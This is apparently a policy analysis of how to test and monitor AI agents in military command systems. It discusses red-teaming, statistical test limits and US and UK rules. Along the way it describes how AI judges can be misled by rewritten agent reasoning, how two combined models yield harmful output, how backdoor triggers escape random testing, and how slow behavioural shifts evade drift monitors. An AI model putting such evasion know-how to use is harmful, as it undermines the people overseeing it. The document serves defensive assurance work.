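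| Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks right | Review each recorded step | Slow for people, and AI judges make mistakes |
| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen | Block any action that breaks a rule | A broad mission goal is too vague to turn into a rule |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Run the same task many times, then monitor for departures | A good average can hide failures on particular tasks |
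| Testers can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was justified | Replay recorded runs and alter one memory at a time | Few systems in use record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach every affected memory in time | Withdraw a fact and look for conclusions that still depend on it | Copies spread before the correction arrives |
| Confidence in the parts also holds for the whole | Test the assembled system in several arrangements | Methods for attacking whole assemblies are immature |
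| Testers can observe the messages between agents | Distort messages and measure the effect | Messages in ordinary language have no fixed form |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin and see how it spreads | Insert known faults | The results cover only the faults that testers insert |
| Testers can detect unexpected abilities or goals | Monitor the agents together over time | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

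No staff could read every step of thousands of runs, so testers may want to use an AI model to judge another's work. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting an agent's recorded reasoning, while leaving its actions unchanged, raised AI judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An outsider who can influence what an agent writes might therefore also mislead its judge, so AI judges are better for picking out runs that a person should read than for certifying a system.

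The paper's best evidence that testing parts separately doesn't predict the safety of the whole comes from an experiment with two models. When researchers attacked each model alone, it complied with harmful requests less than 3 per cent of the time. An attacker who combined the two obtained harmful output 43 per cent of the time. The attacker chose the combination, so a command system designed by its owner might do better, but separate safety certificates for two models are weak evidence that the pair is safe.

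The claim about checking actions against rules is probably the most useful of the ten for a headquarters, because it depends least on predicting the agent's behavior. Testers can try to get a forbidden message past the checking software without knowing why the agent would send it.

None of the ten claims covers human supervision. Richard and colleagues leave it out because it requires experiments on people, and because nobody can tell whether an officer trusts an agent too much without first measuring the agent's reliability. The omission is serious because the public assurances about Agent Network rely on commanders making every decision. The experiments on human reviewers supply some of the missing evidence, but their participants mostly judged single pictures or targets, not an agent whose behaviour changes over weeks.

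### Thirty thousand runs without a failure

Suppose testers want to be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers need enough runs to bring this chance down to 5 per cent when p is 1 in 10,000:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

If one run fails, testers need about 47,000 runs. Automated tests can reach such numbers, but 30,000 exercises with real staff would take 577 years at one a week. The 50 clean exercises in the State B example rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent.

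Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. At the pace of the American strikes on Iran, it would mean one wrong target about every 29 days.

The calculation also requires independent runs. Suppose the 30,000 runs consist of 300 scenarios with 100 repeats each. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the repeats add nothing and the testers really have 300 results. If results within a scenario are only partly alike, with a correlation of 0.5, a standard approximation gives:

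effective runs = 30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 594

That rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 200. Memory causes a similar problem. If the agent stores a false note in run 200 and nobody clears it, every later run may reflect the same mistake. Clearing the memory makes the runs independent again, but the agent being tested then no longer resembles one that has been in service for a month.

Even 30,000 independent test runs would provide little evidence that a system can withstand an attacker. A failure rate is an average over the situations that the testers chose, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. Suppose a backdoor's trigger phrase occurs in one ordinary message in a billion. The chance that 30,000 random messages include it is about 0.003 per cent, but the person who planted the backdoor can trigger it on the first try. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of an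 open-weight model until something works, and the headquarters will see only the final attempt. The coding agent that passed all 720 runs of an outside firm's test still failed most of one researcher's later targeted attempts.

Running many tests is useful for assessing the risk of accidents and for checking that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. For attacks, testers should report who the attackers were, what they knew, how long they had and what they achieved. A commander would learn more from "four people with no inside information raised a false alert in nine days" than from a success rate.

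### Attacking the whole system on purpose

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. For a command system, it should attack the staff and procedures as well as the software. It might plant a forged report, delay the message that would correct it, and record whether the alert level changes and how long officers take to withdraw the false warning.

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has a programme to develop such teams, called SABER. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* explains why they are needed. Researchers have shown that poisoned data and adversarial patterns can work, but usually in much more controlled conditions than those of a battlefield. The agency describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown", which means that nobody has shown these attacks to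 be as effective in the field as they are in the laboratory.

DARPA reports that SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, is especially interested in how an enemy could combine several kinds of attack. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must consider effects on several sensors, and will receive different amounts of information about the system to show how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. This comparison matters because a third actor may know much less about a headquarters than a rival's intelligence service does.

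The programme starts with four months of planning, followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. The exercises include repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the defence company BAE Systems. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. The results will be better evidence about vehicles and drones than about headquarters, because a vehicle that mistakes a painted board for a road visibly goes the wrong way, while a deceived headquarters may look normal until it gives an order.

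Red teams are also limited because they work for a few weeks under rules, while a real attacker may have years and no rules. If a red team finds nothing, the system may be secure, or the team may not have been skilled enough to find its flaws. A headquarters can check the team's skill by hiding a few known flaws in the test version and counting how many the team finds.

Tests can be dangerous, because a planted alarm that escapes from an exercise becomes a false alarm in the live system. Richard and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes in July 2026, in cases involving cyber capabilities. A red team therefore needs a copy of the command system with no route to live forces, and every test message should carry a mark that makes operational equipment reject it.

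### Monitoring, expiry and incident reports

Some evidence can come only from real use, so Richard and colleagues say the authority must keep renewing its decision to field an agent. Monitoring begins with a record of the agent's normal behaviour, such as which sources it usually consults and in what order. Software then looks for departures from that record.

Many monitors update their baseline as they run, so gradual change becomes part of it. An outsider who shifts an agent's behaviour slightly each week could stay below the alarm threshold for months. The remedy is a fixed reference, and one proposal in the paper is to keep a frozen copy of the system exactly as the authority approved it and replay a sample of real inputs through it. If the live agent gives different answers to the same inputs, something in its accumulated memory has probably changed them. The difference may be legitimate,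 because the live agent has learned since approval, so a person has to judge it. The method also can't expose a backdoor that was present at approval, since both copies contain it.

An approval should have an expiry date, and some events should end it sooner, such as a new model, a new data source, another agent joining the system, or behaviour outside the recorded range. Re-examining everything after each event would be slow. American medical regulators let device makers agree in advance on changes they can make without a fresh review, and armed forces could do something similar. An update to an image-recognition model might go ahead if it passes a fixed set of tests, while a new permission to send messages to an air base would always need approval. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how large a change in behaviour should trigger a review.

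Approvals will sometimes expire during a war, when commanders will want to keep using the system. If the only choices are full use and none, they will probably get an extension without new evidence. The approval should therefore specify a reduced role for the system after expiry. For example, an agent whose approval has lapsed might still search documents but no longer rank targets. The approval should also name the person responsible for the decision on continued use.

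Incident reports provide evidence that no test can, because they describe what real outsiders tried. They should include failed attempts, because a forged report that an officer in Hawaii catches may be the only warning a headquarters in Germany gets, particularly if both use the same supplier. The House Armed Services Committee's summary of proposals for the 2027 defence act includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The reports would have to stay secret for a while, because attackers could also learn from them what nearly worked. Staff will file them only if they can report a mistake without ending their careers.

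### American rules

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. It also requires designers to limit the consequences of failures, including the loss of control to outsiders. These are good requirements, but the directive doesn't cover decision-support systems, so a program that draws up the target list for a human officer doesn't have to meet them.

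In June 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that it expected the Pentagon to update the directive soon, perhaps radically. A month later Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

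The AI Acceleration Strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, sets no requirement in its public text for AI to withstand hostile manipulation, though its classified annexes might. It sets a target of having the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It lists security authorisations, testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

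National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, has the strongest public wording on interference. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells software to the government, agencies must ensure that no supplier or adversary can disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also test throughout. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that systems in use should be "robust, steerable, controllable".

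This rule clearly covers corrupted software and loss of service. It covers false inputs less clearly, because a person who broadcasts a fake ship track doesn't disable or modify anything. Agencies could choose to treat deception as a failure of robustness. The memorandum lets them secure the guarantee by contract "or other means". A contract can stop a supplier from switching off a model, but it has no effect on a hacker, so agencies will have to rely mainly on other means.

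Congress has added requirements through the annual defence acts. The 2025 act sets a policy on AI in nuclear command but does not prescribe a test. The 2026 act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. One creates a committee of senior officials to set policy on advanced AI. Others call for a department-wide policy on securing AI against threats such as tampering and prompt injection, and for security standards that AI contractors must meet. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* also notes the act's emphasis on adversarial threats.

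The 2026 act also requires a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to pay for more testing until the framework is ready. The framework will help buyers compare models, but a model is only one part of a command system. A model that passes every assessment could still give a commander false information if it is connected to a feed that outsiders can write to.

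Proposals for the 2027 act include both safeguards and measures to expand the use of AI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee approved rules in June that stress human judgement and responsibility but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The House committee's list includes both the incident reports and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Such provisions can change or be dropped before an act becomes law.

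Whether a requirement is set by law or only by policy matters almost as much as its wording. The Barrier Removal Board can waive a testing rule that exists only in Pentagon policy, but not one set by statute. If Congress wants every targeting system to be red-teamed before use, it will have to require this by law.

### Britain and the international statements

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It applies to AI across defence, so unlike the American directive, it covers advisory software. It builds on the ministry's principle that AI must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. That principle is broad enough to include resistance to forged evidence, but each programme still has to work out how to demonstrate that resistance.

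In November 2024, the United States and China stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls the statement encouraging but nonbinding. It does not address interference, and a leader who used nuclear weapons in response to a forged warning would still comply with it.

Shanahan also mentions a paper submitted to a UN meeting in 2022, in which France, Britain and the United States promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. This promise is wider than the later statement because "informing" covers the reports a leader sees. A draft of an American-led declaration on military AI contained the same commitment, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

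In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of using AI in NC3, urging nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of such systems. Like the US-China statement, it is nonbinding and does not require a state to test whether a third party could deceive its warning system. A state could run such tests without an agreement, and would have good reason to tell its rival that it had done so.

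### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon argues that slow fielding is itself dangerous. The January strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026) reported that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told senators in April that faster responses give an advantage over any adversary that is worse at using AI. An official said an Army corps used AI to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks, a job that usually takes nine to twelve months. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who worked on the automation-bias experiments, called access to leading models "long overdue".

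Fielding updates quickly can also improve safety. Newer models have resisted planted instructions better than older ones, and a headquarters that takes a year to approve an update spends that year using a model with flaws that attackers may already know. The strategy's demand for easily replaceable components would help the Pentagon drop a compromised model. Relying on several suppliers, as the Pentagon now does, makes it harder for any one of them to cut off service.

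Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for judging success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. The strategy's text largely supports this criticism. It ranks projects by speed and impact, and calls for figures on deployment speed, use and effect on missions, but not on wrong targets or successful attacks. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, makes a related complaint about NSPM-11, mainly on grounds of privacy and rights.

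The Army is planning AI agents that would defend its networks automatically, but one Army official feared that vulnerable agents would give attackers more targets. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," the official said (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*).

The Pentagon's argument is convincing for drafting documents, where mistakes are easy to correct, and for urgent security fixes, where delay is plainly harmful. It is much weaker for software that selects targets or warns of attack. An American lead in AI is little use if a third actor can turn American systems against the wrong country, and a faster system leaves people less time to notice the interference. The strategy nevertheless sets the same 30-day goal for every kind of use.

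Thirty days is long enough for some tests. Automated equipment could complete 30,000 runs in that time, at one every 86 seconds. But a serious red-team attack would take longer, as would exercises with the officers who will use the system. A sensible compromise would be to allow new models into low-risk work within the month, but keep them out of targeting and warning until people have attacked the whole system and fixed the flaws they found.

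The office that drives fielding should not also judge whether the tests were good enough. The strategy assigns the Pentagon's chief AI office to measure deployment speed, and the same office has published guidance on testing AI. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the office's new name did not change its mission. An evaluator whose superiors report monthly on deployment speed will find it hard to recommend a delay.

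Under the strategy, exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy also face a funding review. A division that switches off its AI for three days to test whether it can still fight could therefore lose funding, unless the reviewers accept that practising for the loss of AI is part of using it.
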